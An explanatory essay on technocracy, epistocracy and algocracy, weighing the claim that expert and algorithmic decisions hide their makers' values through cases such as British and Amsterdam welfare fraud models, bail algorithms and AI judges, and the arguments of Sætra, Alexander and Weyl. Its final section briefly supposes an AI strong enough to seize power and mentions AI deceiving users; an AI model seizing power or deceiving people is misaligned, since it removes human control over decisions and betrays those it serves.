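# Rule by experts and by algorithm, and the charge that it hides its operators' values

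## What rule by experts and by algorithm means

Technocracy is government by people who hold decision-making power because of their technical or scientific expertise. Central bankers who set interest rates and regulators who license medicines are partial examples, since they are chosen for their training rather than elected. Public bodies now also hand parts of their decisions to software, and some writers would hand much larger parts to artificial intelligence. Supporters expect better and fairer decisions. Critics answer that no method can weigh one public good against another until somebody has decided what each is worth, and that the language of expertise hides who decided.

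Benefit fraud investigation is a routine example of the issue, because someone has to decide how to choose which claimants to investigate. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports an estimated £9.5 billion in British benefit overpayments in 2024-25 from fraud and error combined. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays those benefits, serves more than 23 million people and cannot look closely at all of them. Investigations can also do harm. In Amsterdam, officials can request bank records and sometimes visit a claimant's home unannounced. More than half of the city's investigations of new applications find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

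### One decision under three kinds of rule

Under a technocracy, the legislature would pass the question to fraud investigators and statisticians, who would write the selection rule themselves. Writers disagree about how much power this gives the experts. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, holds that politicians or the people decide what a good society is, and the experts only find the most effective way to achieve it. The legislature might, for example, tell the experts to recover as much money as possible without harassing honest claimants. But these aims conflict, and the instruction does not specify how much harassment is acceptable for each pound recovered. Other writers use "technocracy" for a system in which the experts decide that trade-off too.

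Epistocracy is government that distributes political power according to knowledge or competence. On Sætra's account, the relevant knowledge is of politics, history and economics rather than engineering. The standard modern example is John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Applied to benefit fraud, his proposal would still let residents vote on the selection rule, but would give extra votes to those who pass a test on welfare law and public finance.

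"Epistocracy" can also mean rule by any group that holds power because it supposedly knows better, even if only briefly and over one kind of decision. In this wider sense, technocracy is a kind of epistocracy, and so is deference to a machine. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) applies the term to the idea that citizens should defer to an AI because it is wiser than they are. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, contrast epistocratic ways of choosing an AI system's values with democratic ones.

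Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* defines algocracy as governance in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in decisions and understand them. The definition builds on the work of the sociologist A. Aneesh. In Aneesh's scheme, prices steer behaviour in a market, laws and regulations in a bureaucracy, and algorithms in an algocracy, though real institutions mix them. Danaher uses the term neutrally and does not mean computers that seize power for their own ends. Technocracy and epistocracy describe who holds power, whereas algocracy describes how power is exercised, so either an elected council or a committee of experts can run an algocratic system.

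Danaher also borrows a scale of human involvement from the debate on military drones. With a human in the loop, the software picks targets for a tax audit only when an official asks it to. With a human on the loop, it sifts the data constantly and issues recommendations that officials may refuse. With humans out of the loop, it sends out the demands automatically.

The DWP has run a system near the middle of that scale since May 2022. It covers advances on Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, which new claimants can request while they wait for a first payment. Previously, every applicant for an advance had to attend a face-to-face meeting (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). Now a machine-learning model trained on records of past claims scores each request for the probability of fraud or error. If the score passes a threshold, the department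 withholds payment until a caseworker has reviewed the request. The caseworker doesn't see the score or know whether the model flagged the request, because the department also sends a control group of requests for review. The caseworker's finding is then fed back into the model as new data.

The department stresses that a member of staff always makes the final decision, but this is true only of requests that reach staff. Approval is automatic when neither the model nor another fraud check raises a concern, so the software largely determines which claimants staff look at. In 2026 IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was testing machine learning on a larger task, choosing which existing Universal Credit claims to review. Staff would still decide each case, and some of the selection criteria would stay confidential.

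### From philosopher-kings to risk scores

Discussions of rule by experts usually start with Plato's *Republic*, from the fourth century BC. Plato compared democratic Athens to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm and ignore the one person who knows how to navigate. He wanted expertise to replace popular opinion and the orators who swayed it. His philosopher-kings would know the good itself, which is more than most later advocates of expert rule have claimed for their experts.

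Henri de Saint-Simon, a French social theorist writing after the Revolution, wanted scientists and industrialists to take over from nobles, clergy and lawyers. In a parable of 1819, he argued that losing its three thousand best scientists, artists and craftsmen would cripple France, while losing its royal family, ministers and high officials would do no political harm. He has long been associated with the slogan that the administration of things would replace the government of people.

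The American Technocracy movement, led by the engineer Howard Scott, was most prominent in the winter of 1932-33. It wanted to replace the price system. Engineers would measure production in units of energy and issue citizens energy certificates instead of money, and politicians would have little left to do. The timing fits Sætra's remark that technocracy tends to flourish in periods of panic and crisis, when efficiency looks urgent.

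The first algorithms in public administration had a more modest purpose, to replace one official's judgement about one file. These early systems were of the kind that *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) classes as hand-coded: people write the decision rules, typically for benefit entitlement, and the computer applies them. Even these can surprise their makers, who may understand a rule but not foresee how it will interact with real data. Later systems learned their rules from records. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, mentions two that drew wide scrutiny. Austria's employment service had an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three tiers, with gender and care obligations among its variables. The Netherlands used one called SyRI to look for welfare fraud until 2020, when a court in The Hague found it unlawful under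 the article of the European Convention on Human Rights that protects private life.

The larger ambition has since come back. Sætra's article concerns a hypothetical AI that would devise policy for a whole society. It would replace human technocrats, while politicians or the people would still set the goals.

### Neutral, impartial and correct

A decision is neutral if it favours no contested value, impartial if it favours no person, and correct if it reaches the right answer. It can have any one of these qualities without the others, though people use the three words as interchangeable praise.

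A decision can be factually correct without being impartial, as a Dutch case from 1984 illustrates. Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, lost her benefits after a neighbour who worked at the local welfare office secretly watched her home and noted a male friend's visits. She went to court and won. If the friend had been supporting her, the office would have been correct about the facts, but the decision would still not have been impartial, because it came from one neighbour's choice of whom to watch.

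A lottery, by contrast, is perfectly impartial but often wrong. The DWP found its model around three times more effective than random selection at identifying fraud risk. Adopting a lottery is not neutral either, because it puts equal exposure to investigation above money recovered.

Amsterdam supplies the fullest example. Between 2019 and 2023 the city developed Smart Check, a model meant to replace the caseworker who first decides which welfare applications go to an investigator. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as total assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. Every applicant faced the same formula and the same cut-off score of 0.56, which is one good sense of "impartial". The results were uneven all the same. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*,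 obtained the figures for the first version of the model:

| What the measure compares | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of those flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of the whole group flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share flagged among people who warranted no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

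If fairness means that a flag should be equally reliable for everyone, this model was harder on Dutch applicants. By every other measure in the table, it was harder on non-Dutch applicants. Better engineering does not remove this conflict, because where the true rate of faulty applications differs between groups, narrowing the gap on one measure widens it on another. The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it was concerned about the harm to people investigated without cause. Lighthouse Reports calls such a choice "a question of values and context". The choice is not neutral, though it is compatible with impartiality because it favours no individual.

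Human caseworkers showed bias too. The Pulitzer Center reports that when the city tested its existing process, it found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, whereas the first model wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch nationals more often.

"Correct" may mean only that a flagged application did contain an error, or it may mean that the decision was morally right. Even the first depended partly on judgement in Amsterdam, where the city admitted that the label "investigation worthy" was open to interpretation. Someone who believes, as Plato did, that moral questions have right answers can give up neutrality, since a wise ruler would favour the better value over the worse. The neutrality claim is that technical expertise can settle a public question without favouring any contested value. It therefore differs from the belief that a sufficiently intelligent ruler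 or machine will arrive at the correct values, and an argument that refutes one may not refute the other. Supporters of expert rule do not always need either. Sætra, for instance, holds out the prospect of "fair and impartial political outcomes", which is a promise about how people are treated.

### The critique, step by step

The case against the neutrality claim runs as follows.

1. Every policy ranks some outcomes above others.
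2. Facts alone do not fix the ranking.
3. Whoever designs the method supplies the ranking.
4. Calling the result expertise hides that choice.

Few people dispute that policies rank outcomes. The DWP's own fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), makes two sensible rankings. It rejects doing nothing about fraud because money would be lost, and it rejects demanding full evidence from everyone because that would be inefficient and burden legitimate claimants.

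The claim about facts is sound if "facts" means what data and science can establish. A statistician can work out how many honest claimants a given threshold will catch, but that calculation doesn't settle whether the number is too high. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) argue that government by optimisation in general has this problem, because no established science determines which goal to optimise for. Someone who believes in moral facts would add that those facts would settle how to rank the goals if anybody knew them. The dispute is then over whether experts or machines know them.

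The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is a clear example of an operator supplying the ranking itself. Equality analysis usually counts an outcome as good if every group is equally likely to experience it. The DWP set that test aside, arguing that fraud risk is not evenly spread across types of claim. It looked instead for consistency between how often the model refers a group and how often those referrals prove right. There is a reasonable case for this change, but the department made it for its own model. Sætra would reply that elected politicians can supply the ranking and leave only the execution to technicians. They can in principle, but councillors in Amsterdam heard about Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials had set for the pilot to begin and some four years after design work started. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the council was being informed rather than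 asked.

The last step is called values laundering, which means presenting a contested value judgement as the output of a neutral technical process. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) uses the term for AI systems that purport to resolve value-laden trade-offs without human participation, and notes that others have said much the same of scientific advice to governments. This step describes how people present their methods, and it can be false in a given case, because an operator can publish its ranking and defend it.

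### Unavoidable, concealed, self-serving

The critique contains three charges of increasing strength. Writers shift between them, although evidence for a weaker charge is not evidence for a stronger one. The mildest is that any method for making public decisions must involve values. A stronger one is that the operators (the people and organisations that commission, design, train, configure or run a decision system) conceal those values. The strongest is that those values serve the operators' interests.

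Amsterdam's Smart Check shows that a system can require a choice between values without its operators hiding that choice. The table above clearly shows that a designer must choose. The city gave journalists its code and documents when they asked, listed Smart Check on a public register and explained why it preferred one definition of fairness. The strongest support for the charge of concealment is IJmker's comment that all the careful protocols obscured larger political questions, such as what the city thinks of profiling in the first place.

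Self-interest explains the city's conduct even less well. The city did hope to save €2.4 million a year, and it continued the experiment after its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, called in March 2022 for it to stop. But it chose its fairness measure with wrongly investigated people in mind, and it abandoned the project when the live pilot flagged more applicants than intended and the bias shifted against women and Dutch nationals.

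The British case gives more support to the charge of concealment. The DWP carried out a fairness analysis in early 2024 and declined to publish it, while stating in its annual report that the results raised no immediate concerns. A later analysis, published in July 2025, showed that the model over-referred non-UK nationals and claimants aged 45 and above, relative to how often those referrals proved right. The department has assured the IMA, the body that monitors the rights of European citizens in Britain, that nationality is not an input (IMA, 2026). Trendall found that the department still withholds 17 fields of information from its entry in the government's register of algorithms. It says disclosure would help fraudsters, and the National Audit Office accepts that public bodies have to balance transparency against that risk. The withheld material is also mostly data and operating detail.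 The department's test of a good outcome, which contains the value judgement, has been public since July 2025.

It is harder to establish that the judgement serves the department. The department assessed its own work and found it "reasonable and proportionate" to continue, so it had an opportunity to act in its own interest. The gain so far is small, an estimated £4.4 million over three years, with no figure for what the model cost. To prove the charge, a critic would have to show that another defensible choice of values was available and that the department benefited more from the one it made.

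Advocates of rule by experts or machines argue that these would make better decisions than voters and politicians do. Critics, including the economist Glen Weyl, argue that expert methods reflect the values of the people who make them. Democratic objectors argue that being right doesn't give anyone the right to rule, and Danaher's worry about legitimacy belongs with this view. The three groups disagree about whether technical choices can be separated from value choices, whose values language models reflect, whether greater intelligence brings better moral judgement, whether the people governed can set and check the values, and whether AI should ever decide for the whole world.

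## The case for letting experts and machines decide

Supporters of expert rule usually begin with the failings of ordinary politics. Politicians and voters pursue their own interests and can take in only so much information. Experts share these failings to a lesser degree, and a machine might have fewer still. In his 2020 article, Sætra builds on that possibility to argue that AI should make policy.

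### Sætra's shallow defence

The argument has three premises.

1. The first purpose of politics is to find a society's fundamental moral values, and people should judge policies by those values.
2. A society should adopt the policies that come out best by that standard.
3. AI is better than people at finding and carrying out the best policies in certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic questions.

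If all three are true, a society has reason to let AI find and enact its policies in those areas. Sætra calls the defence "shallow" because it holds only if the objections to it fail, and because he mostly sets aside bias, privacy and personal freedom. He assumes the third premise without proving it. He didn't think the AI of 2020 could do the job, and wrote that his paper would be void if no AI ever could. The closest he had to a working example was the AI Economist, a program that designed tax policies that raised productivity and reduced inequality in a simulated economy.

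His thought experiment, the magical decision box, assumes the third premise. A society finds a box of unknown origin that takes in information, goals and constraints and returns policies. In rigorous tests, these policies serve the chosen goals much better than those of human experts, and nobody has found a major error. Nobody can work out how the box reaches its answers, even afterwards. Anyone who would still refuse to use it must object to something other than bad policy, and Sætra considers five such objections.

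The first objection is that people need politics to live well, a view that goes back to Aristotle. Sætra answers that Aristotle also ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's, and that few citizens of modern democracies take much part in politics. He thinks more people could follow public debate and join in if it concerned only fundamental values.

A second objection is that people will not regard a government as legitimate unless they take part in it. Sætra replies that everyone would be equally free to argue about goals and equally shut out of making policy, which he considers more equal than any existing democracy. He also cites WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design the algorithm for a food donation delivery service. The service became more efficient and its results seemed fairer. But people can agree on how to share out donated food much more easily than on taxation.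 His reply also addresses only whether people would accept such a government, not whether it would have a right to their obedience.

Others object that machines have no morality and so should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. Sætra thinks this would rule out too much, including self-driving cars and the software that banks and courts already use for loans and bail. He adds that a machine with no moral character cannot be morally corrupted. He cares most that a person is accountable for the decision.

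The fourth objection is that nobody could understand the AI's reasoning. Sætra would judge the AI by its results, as politicians judge economists whose methods they cannot follow. The comparison is weaker than it looks because other economists can follow those methods and object in public, but nobody can check the AI's reasoning. Sætra concedes part of this, acknowledging that people know roughly how human leaders fail, while a machine might err in ways that nobody could detect or correct.

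Finally, it is unclear who would answer for a machine's policies. Politicians answer for civil servants because they supposedly control them, but they would not control an AI with wide freedom to make policy. Sætra suggests holding the AI's producers legally responsible, or setting up a council of people to oversee it. He accepts that few people now have the skills to serve on such a council, and says the population would have to be educated first.

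He concludes that the objections do not defeat AI technocracy as long as it meets certain conditions. People must keep democratic control of society's fundamental goals. Somebody must monitor the system for bias and unintended effects. There must also be a backup, so that people can step in if the system fails or if they want to reduce its role. He points to the Covid-19 pandemic, which caused problems for many models trained on normal behaviour.

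Real AI also differs from the box because companies make it. Nobody made the box, so no group has a particular reason to object to its rule. Sætra accepts that companies' AI systems will reflect some of their makers' values and that most of these makers want to maximise profit, but he treats this as a reason for strong supervision rather than for abandoning the idea. Still, the thought experiment supports rule by a machine without operators, and every machine a government could buy has them.

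### Alexander's case for formal rules

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, is more concerned about biased decision-makers than ignorant ones. His 2021 Astral Codex Ten post *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, a response to an essay by Weyl, defends formal rules, which are fixed procedures, such as a formula, test score or vote count, that replace case-by-case judgement. He disputes much else in Weyl's essay but says he is not defending technocracy.

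Alexander thinks the point of formal rules is that they ignore everything their designers left out, which is also the usual complaint about them. He compares adopting one to tying yourself to a mast so that you cannot follow the Sirens. An official who is free to consider everything could take an applicant's race or a donor's cheque into account.

Electoral districts are one of Alexander's examples. When American politicians draw the boundaries by judgement, they tend to produce contorted shapes that favour their own party. Mathematicians have devised procedures that divide a state into compact polygons. A wise and impartial committee might draw better districts, but Alexander doubts that states would reliably produce one.

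He makes a similar argument about university admissions. By his account, American deans in the 1920s found that entrance tests admitted more Jewish students than they wanted, and switched to a "holistic" assessment of each applicant. He believes that the same discretion now works against Asian applicants and in favour of donors' children. He also says that schools find more gifted minority pupils by giving every child an IQ test than by asking teachers to pick them out.

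Planners in the San Francisco Bay Area consult residents, who mostly oppose new buildings, so little housing gets built and many people cannot afford a home. Alexander favoured SB 50, a California bill that never became law. It would have used fixed rules to limit zoning decisions and denied neighbours a say, putting other people's need for homes above the neighbours' interests. The case therefore supports using formal rules to enforce a choice between values, but it doesn't show that rules can be neutral between them.

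Alexander gives two reasons why formal rules guard against bias. A short rule can carry only a crude bias, and everyone can inspect it.

Counting the possibilities shows why the first reason is strong. Suppose an admissions officer decides on 1,000 applicants one at a time. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of who gets in, and a prejudiced officer can choose any of them. Now suppose the university must use a rule short enough to write in 20 binary digits. There are only 2²⁰ such rules, or about a million, and very probably none of them excludes exactly the applicants the officer dislikes. Whoever designs the rule can tilt the results only roughly, for example by giving mathematics less weight than English.

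Keeping a rule short limits how precisely its designer can aim a bias, but a short rule can still do great harm if it relies on the right fact. Around 1900, several southern American states required voters to pass a literacy test, but exempted men whose ancestors had been able to vote in the mid-1860s. The exemption did not mention race, yet it covered most white men and almost no Black men. The Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's version in 1915. Public inspection is the stronger half of the argument, because readers could see the exemption's purpose from the date in its text.

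Alexander does not claim that rules always beat judgement. He thinks researchers should test which works better for each kind of decision.

### Short rules and neural networks

Unlike short rules, large neural networks compute their outputs from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can work out a network's policy by reading those numbers. A network of that size can reproduce almost any list of admissions, including the one the prejudiced officer would have chosen, so Alexander's first protection no longer applies. If the training data consist of that officer's past decisions, the network may reproduce the prejudice without anyone intending it.

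The second protection survives in a weaker form. An auditor can run a network on thousands of invented applications, change only the applicant's nationality, and compare the results. This is much harder with an official, who may notice the test and behave better. But an audit finds only the biases that somebody thought to look for, whereas anyone who reads a nine-line formula can see everything in it.

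Governments can sometimes use a rule that is both readable and accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on the scores that criminal courts use to predict whether someone will reoffend or miss a court date. Most of these tools are old-fashioned statistical formulas. The evidence that machine learning predicts crime better is mixed, possibly because the inputs are few and simple, such as age, criminal history and pending charges.

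A statistical score can also be opaque for commercial reasons. COMPAS, a score that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, uses over 130 undisclosed variables, according to *Psychological AI*. The same article reports that COMPAS predicts no better than low-paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the workers probably did so well because the researchers told them after each guess whether they had been right. People did considerably worse when other researchers withheld that feedback.

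Machine learning helps most when the inputs are text, images or sound. An AI that made policy for a whole society would presumably need a lot of such material, so a short formula could not replace it. This makes Sætra's case hard to combine with Alexander's. Alexander trusts a rule because everyone can check it, while Sætra would trust an AI because of its record, even though nobody can check its reasoning.

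### Statistical rules against expert judgement

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book reviewing studies that compared statistical prediction with clinicians' judgement. The statistical method did at least as well in practically every study, although many of the formulas were crude and some of the clinicians had extra information. Later researchers found similar results for business bankruptcy, parole violation and heart attacks.

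The best-known example concerns a diagnosis on which clinicians should have had the advantage. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory is a long questionnaire that gives each patient a score on several scales, and psychologists used the pattern of scores to tell psychosis from neurosis. Meehl himself predicted in 1956 that the pattern would matter too much for any simple sum of scores to match an experienced clinician. Alpha Architect (2013) reprints the abstract in which another psychologist, Lewis Goldberg, describes that prediction. The Goldberg rule is just such a sum:

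L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt

Each abbreviation stands for the patient's score on one scale, such as Pa for paranoia. A total below 45 indicates neurosis, and a higher total indicates psychosis. The rule was right about 70% of the time, compared with 67% for the best of the 29 clinicians Goldberg tested.

Alexander reports that doctors who received the rule's answer and could override it usually still did worse than the rule alone, even after being warned that this would happen. He says he does not know whether the same is true of public decisions, but if it is, letting a person override the rule could make those decisions worse.

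Statistical methods have a moderate advantage on average. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) combined 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, drawn from 56 years of research. In the most rigorous group of studies, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. The gap varied with the type of prediction, the formula and the information available.

### The bail study

Bail decisions are closer to the work of government. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant awaits trial in jail or is released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used records from New York City to ask whether a machine-learning model could make these decisions better. By law, the judges were to consider only a narrow set of risks, so the goal was unusually clear.

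The main difficulty was that researchers can see whether a released defendant came back to court, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues got around much of this problem because the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others. From the defendants whom lenient judges had released, they had the model pick the riskiest for jail until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge, and then compared the outcomes with the stricter judge's. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges had jailed, they tried a range of assumptions about how they would have behaved.

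The judges were inconsistent. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. The additional people whom stricter judges jailed came from across the range of predicted risk, not just the top. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, tending to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

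In simulations, the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Either gain was possible with smaller racial disparities. A model that imitated the judges' decisions also did better than the judges at reducing crime, which suggests that much of the benefit came from consistency.

These figures are the upper end of what a simulation produced, and no judge used the model. In the study, "crime" mainly means failure to appear in court. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later re-analysed the data with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, he found that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, and that using an algorithm where those mistakes occurred gave better results. Whether replacing every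 human decision with the algorithm gave better results depended on one's policy preferences.

### Trials with real judges

Field trials have given less encouraging results. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges. The score is based on nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge saw it in a randomly chosen half of 1,891 cases. Seeing the score raised the judge's agreement with its recommendation by about 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

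The researchers also estimated that the score alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble without it. A large language model in the judge's place would have done worse too. These results count against the idea that any simple formula will beat an experienced official. They don't refute the New York study, because Kleinberg and colleagues trained a complex model on local records, whereas the Public Safety Assessment uses the same simple scoring everywhere.

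In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a further experiment, on deciding which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

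Anyone who shares Alexander's distrust of discretion will see this as a strong argument for AI judges. But Posner notes that law students also apply rules rigidly, and he asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. More accurate models will not resolve this disagreement, which is about whether a judge who responds to sympathy is biased or is using discretion well. Posner also doubts that the reasons an AI gives are what produced its decision. If he is right, a model's written judgment does not allow the kind of inspection that makes a formal rule trustworthy.

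The largest trial so far tested AI as an assistant. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. One received an AI tool called JudgeGPT with training in how to use it, another received the tool with only general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. In a district with a typical share of judges from the first group, courts resolved about 6.3% more cases a year. Appeals fell slightly, so the extra speed does not seem to have led to worse decisions. The judges mostly used the tool to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting. Because they still decided the cases themselves, the trial is good evidence for giving officials AI tools but little evidence on whether to replace them.

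### What the position needs to be true

Supporters need a way to tell whether a machine's policies are better. Researchers who study bail can check whether a defendant missed a court date, but even their records are imperfect, because many crimes go unreported and the number of arrests depends partly on police resources. Sætra's third premise covers much larger questions, such as tax and pandemic policy. The effects of these policies may take years to appear, and nobody can observe what a rejected policy would have done. A simulation can estimate these outcomes only if the simulated people behave like real ones.

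They also need the backup to work. If officials stop making policy for a decade, some will lose the skill and others will never learn it. Sætra's condition that people can take back control would then be hard to meet, even if the law still gave them the power.

The position depends most on goals being separable from means. If choosing the means also involves choosing between goals, the AI, or whoever built it, is making some of the choices that Sætra reserves for the public. Sætra himself says that technical issues are also political.

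The Public Safety Assessment is a practical attempt to separate prediction from value judgments. Its scores are the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction turns them into recommendations using its own framework, which reflects local circumstances and values. The recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions in Dane County and more lenient in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from the Utah counties. Judges who did not see the assessment required cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7% of their cases, and judges who did see it in 46.1%.

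Imai and colleagues also show how much a complete statement of goals must include. A risk score estimates only what will happen if the court releases someone without bail. Requiring bail might prevent a crime, make no difference, or make a crime more likely, and a court that cares about this has to say how good or bad each result is. Utah judges have four options: release, low bail, high bail or detention. The defendant may or may not be rearrested after each, so somebody has to assign eight values. The list grows if the court also wants to count the wrong of detaining someone who would have done no harm. The choice of values affected how the judges compared with the risk assessment. A legislature could debate eight numbers in public, but a national budget would need a far longer list, and Sætra's division of labour requires the public or its representatives to settle that list before the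 AI starts work.

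## The case that expert methods carry their makers' values

The economist Glen Weyl doubts that anyone could write a complete list of a society's goals in advance. In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, Weyl (2019) argues that every formal method leaves out something important, and that what it leaves out depends on who designed it. He writes as an insider who grew up in Silicon Valley as the child of technology executives, took a doctorate in economics and became known for designing auctions and other formal procedures. He counts his own book *Radical Markets*, written with Eric Posner, among the works with these faults.

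He criticises one kind of expert rule, in which people who trained in formal methods and rose on merit use economic models, statistics and computing to optimise social outcomes. They start from an abstract goal such as welfare, choose a measurable proxy such as national income, and look for policies that raise it. The public may judge the results and contribute through votes, bets or "likes", but the experts treat most other contributions as noise. Sætra's proposal is roughly the same, with a machine in place of the experts.

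### Blind spots and social position

A model has to leave things out. Weyl borrows an observation from the writer Jorge Luis Borges that a perfectly accurate map would be as large as the country and therefore useless. Omissions would do less harm if they were random, but every formal method depends on a small community of specialists who decide what counts as valid work and who are unlike the rest of the population.

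Weyl expects specialists to overlook gaps that do not affect people like themselves. He also expects them to treat political assumptions as technical ones, because everyone they know shares those assumptions, and to defend their own pay and status in technical language. He expects these biases to get worse the more isolated specialists are from everyone else, even if they mean well.

On Weyl's account, experts may hide a value judgement from the public because they have not noticed making it, so honesty alone will not prevent the concealment. This differs from the usual charge, in which critics imply that operators know what values they are hiding.

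School choice is one of Weyl's examples. In some American cities, families rank the schools they want and an algorithm assigns the places. Economists design these algorithms to meet precise standards of fairness. For instance, no child should lose a place to a child with lower priority at the same school. But the algorithm works within one district and takes the existing schools and boundaries as given. Weyl objects that a proof of fairness at this level shuts down arguments about segregation, busing and the taxes that pay for schools. Taking the boundaries as given is certainly a value judgement, but he doesn't show that people argue less about segregation in cities that use these algorithms.

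Weyl's other cases come closer to showing experts serving their own interests. Before the financial crisis of 2008, regulators moved in the same circles as bankers and had little contact with the borrowers who were getting into trouble. When governments sold radio frequencies through complicated auctions, bidders who coordinated made large profits, and Weyl says that many of them were auction experts on friendly terms with the designers. If he is right, the auctions are much stronger evidence that methods serve their makers than the benefit fraud systems in London and Amsterdam are.

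### Why judging outcomes comes too late

If the public may judge only final outcomes, the harm has to happen before anybody reconsiders the method. Weyl's gravest example is the famine of the early 1930s in Soviet Ukraine, which killed millions. Stalin's planners wanted to pay for industry by taking as much surplus grain as they could. They believed that Ukrainian nationalists were exaggerating the shortages, so they punished people who reported hunger. The reports stopped, and by the time the evidence was overwhelming, it was too late to prevent the famine.

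Weyl writes that most historical accounts do not suggest Stalin intended the famine deaths. Historians disagree about this much more sharply than he implies. If Stalin did intend them, the famine is evidence about tyranny rather than experts' blind spots.

In a more recent case that fits the argument better, Facebook selected posts to maximise engagement. Weyl holds that this helped to incite a genocide in Myanmar. Local organisations could see the danger, but a measure of engagement did not capture what they knew.

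Weyl also points out that experts communicate by writing papers and arguing in seminars, not through votes and likes, because a number cannot express everything they need to tell each other. If specialists need that much language to understand a problem, the people who live with it presumably do too. This may be his best argument, since it relies on how experts behave and not on a choice of historical disasters.

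### Optimality, fidelity and legibility

Weyl does not want experts to stop designing things. He wants them to balance three goals:

- optimality, or how well a design performs according to its own model
- fidelity, or how closely the model matches the world
- legibility, or how well people outside the expert group can understand and criticise the design.

These goals conflict in radio auctions. A licence for one city may be worth more to a company that also wins the city next door. An auction can account for this by accepting bids on packages of licences and using a computer to search for the most valuable combination of bids. But few outsiders can follow the calculation or tell whether a bidder has exploited it. Weyl contrasts these auctions with property websites, which are cruder but which anyone can understand because they simply post a price.

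In his experience, experts are often willing to improve fidelity but give legibility almost no weight. He would accept a small loss of legibility in return for a large gain in one of the other two, provided that designers can repair the loss fairly quickly. He admires 99DOTS, a cheap way to check that patients finish a course of medicine. Each pill covers a telephone number that the patient rings after taking the pill. Health services had previously tried much more expensive forms of surveillance.

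The advice is hard to apply, because nobody can measure legibility. Weyl accepts this, describing legibility as whatever is left once designers have formalised everything they can. He notes that under one mathematical definition of an "obvious" procedure, chess would be obvious and ordinary conversation extremely complicated. Without a measure, designers must judge for themselves whether a loss of legibility is small, and Weyl has given reasons to distrust their judgement. His solution is for engineers to design alongside colleagues from the humanities and answer to a wide range of users.

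### The "genius dictator"

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, even when the systems become very powerful. Weyl regards it as an extreme form of technocracy because an aligned AI would still be a formal system that a small group had built according to its own idea of the good. He argues that if small groups always miss something essential, they cannot solve the alignment problem as they have posed it.

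Weyl compares their work to a "genius dictator alignment problem," the problem of ensuring that a brilliant dictator serves the public. Anyone who tries to solve that problem has already accepted the dictator. Most democrats would instead ask how to stop one person from holding so much power, and would call a dictator friendly only to the extent that he gave power away. For AI, Weyl likewise wants institutions to prevent any small group of people or machines from dominating, and wants users to be able to see an AI's goals and how it is likely to fail.

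The comparison is a good objection to plans for a single AI to rule, but a weaker one to alignment research in general. A company that never gives its AI any political power still needs the AI to follow instructions and not deceive its users. Refusing to let an AI rule also helps only if somebody can enforce the refusal, and an AI strong enough to seize power would not need permission. Weyl overstated the neglect of legibility, too, since some researchers were already studying how neural networks reach their outputs.

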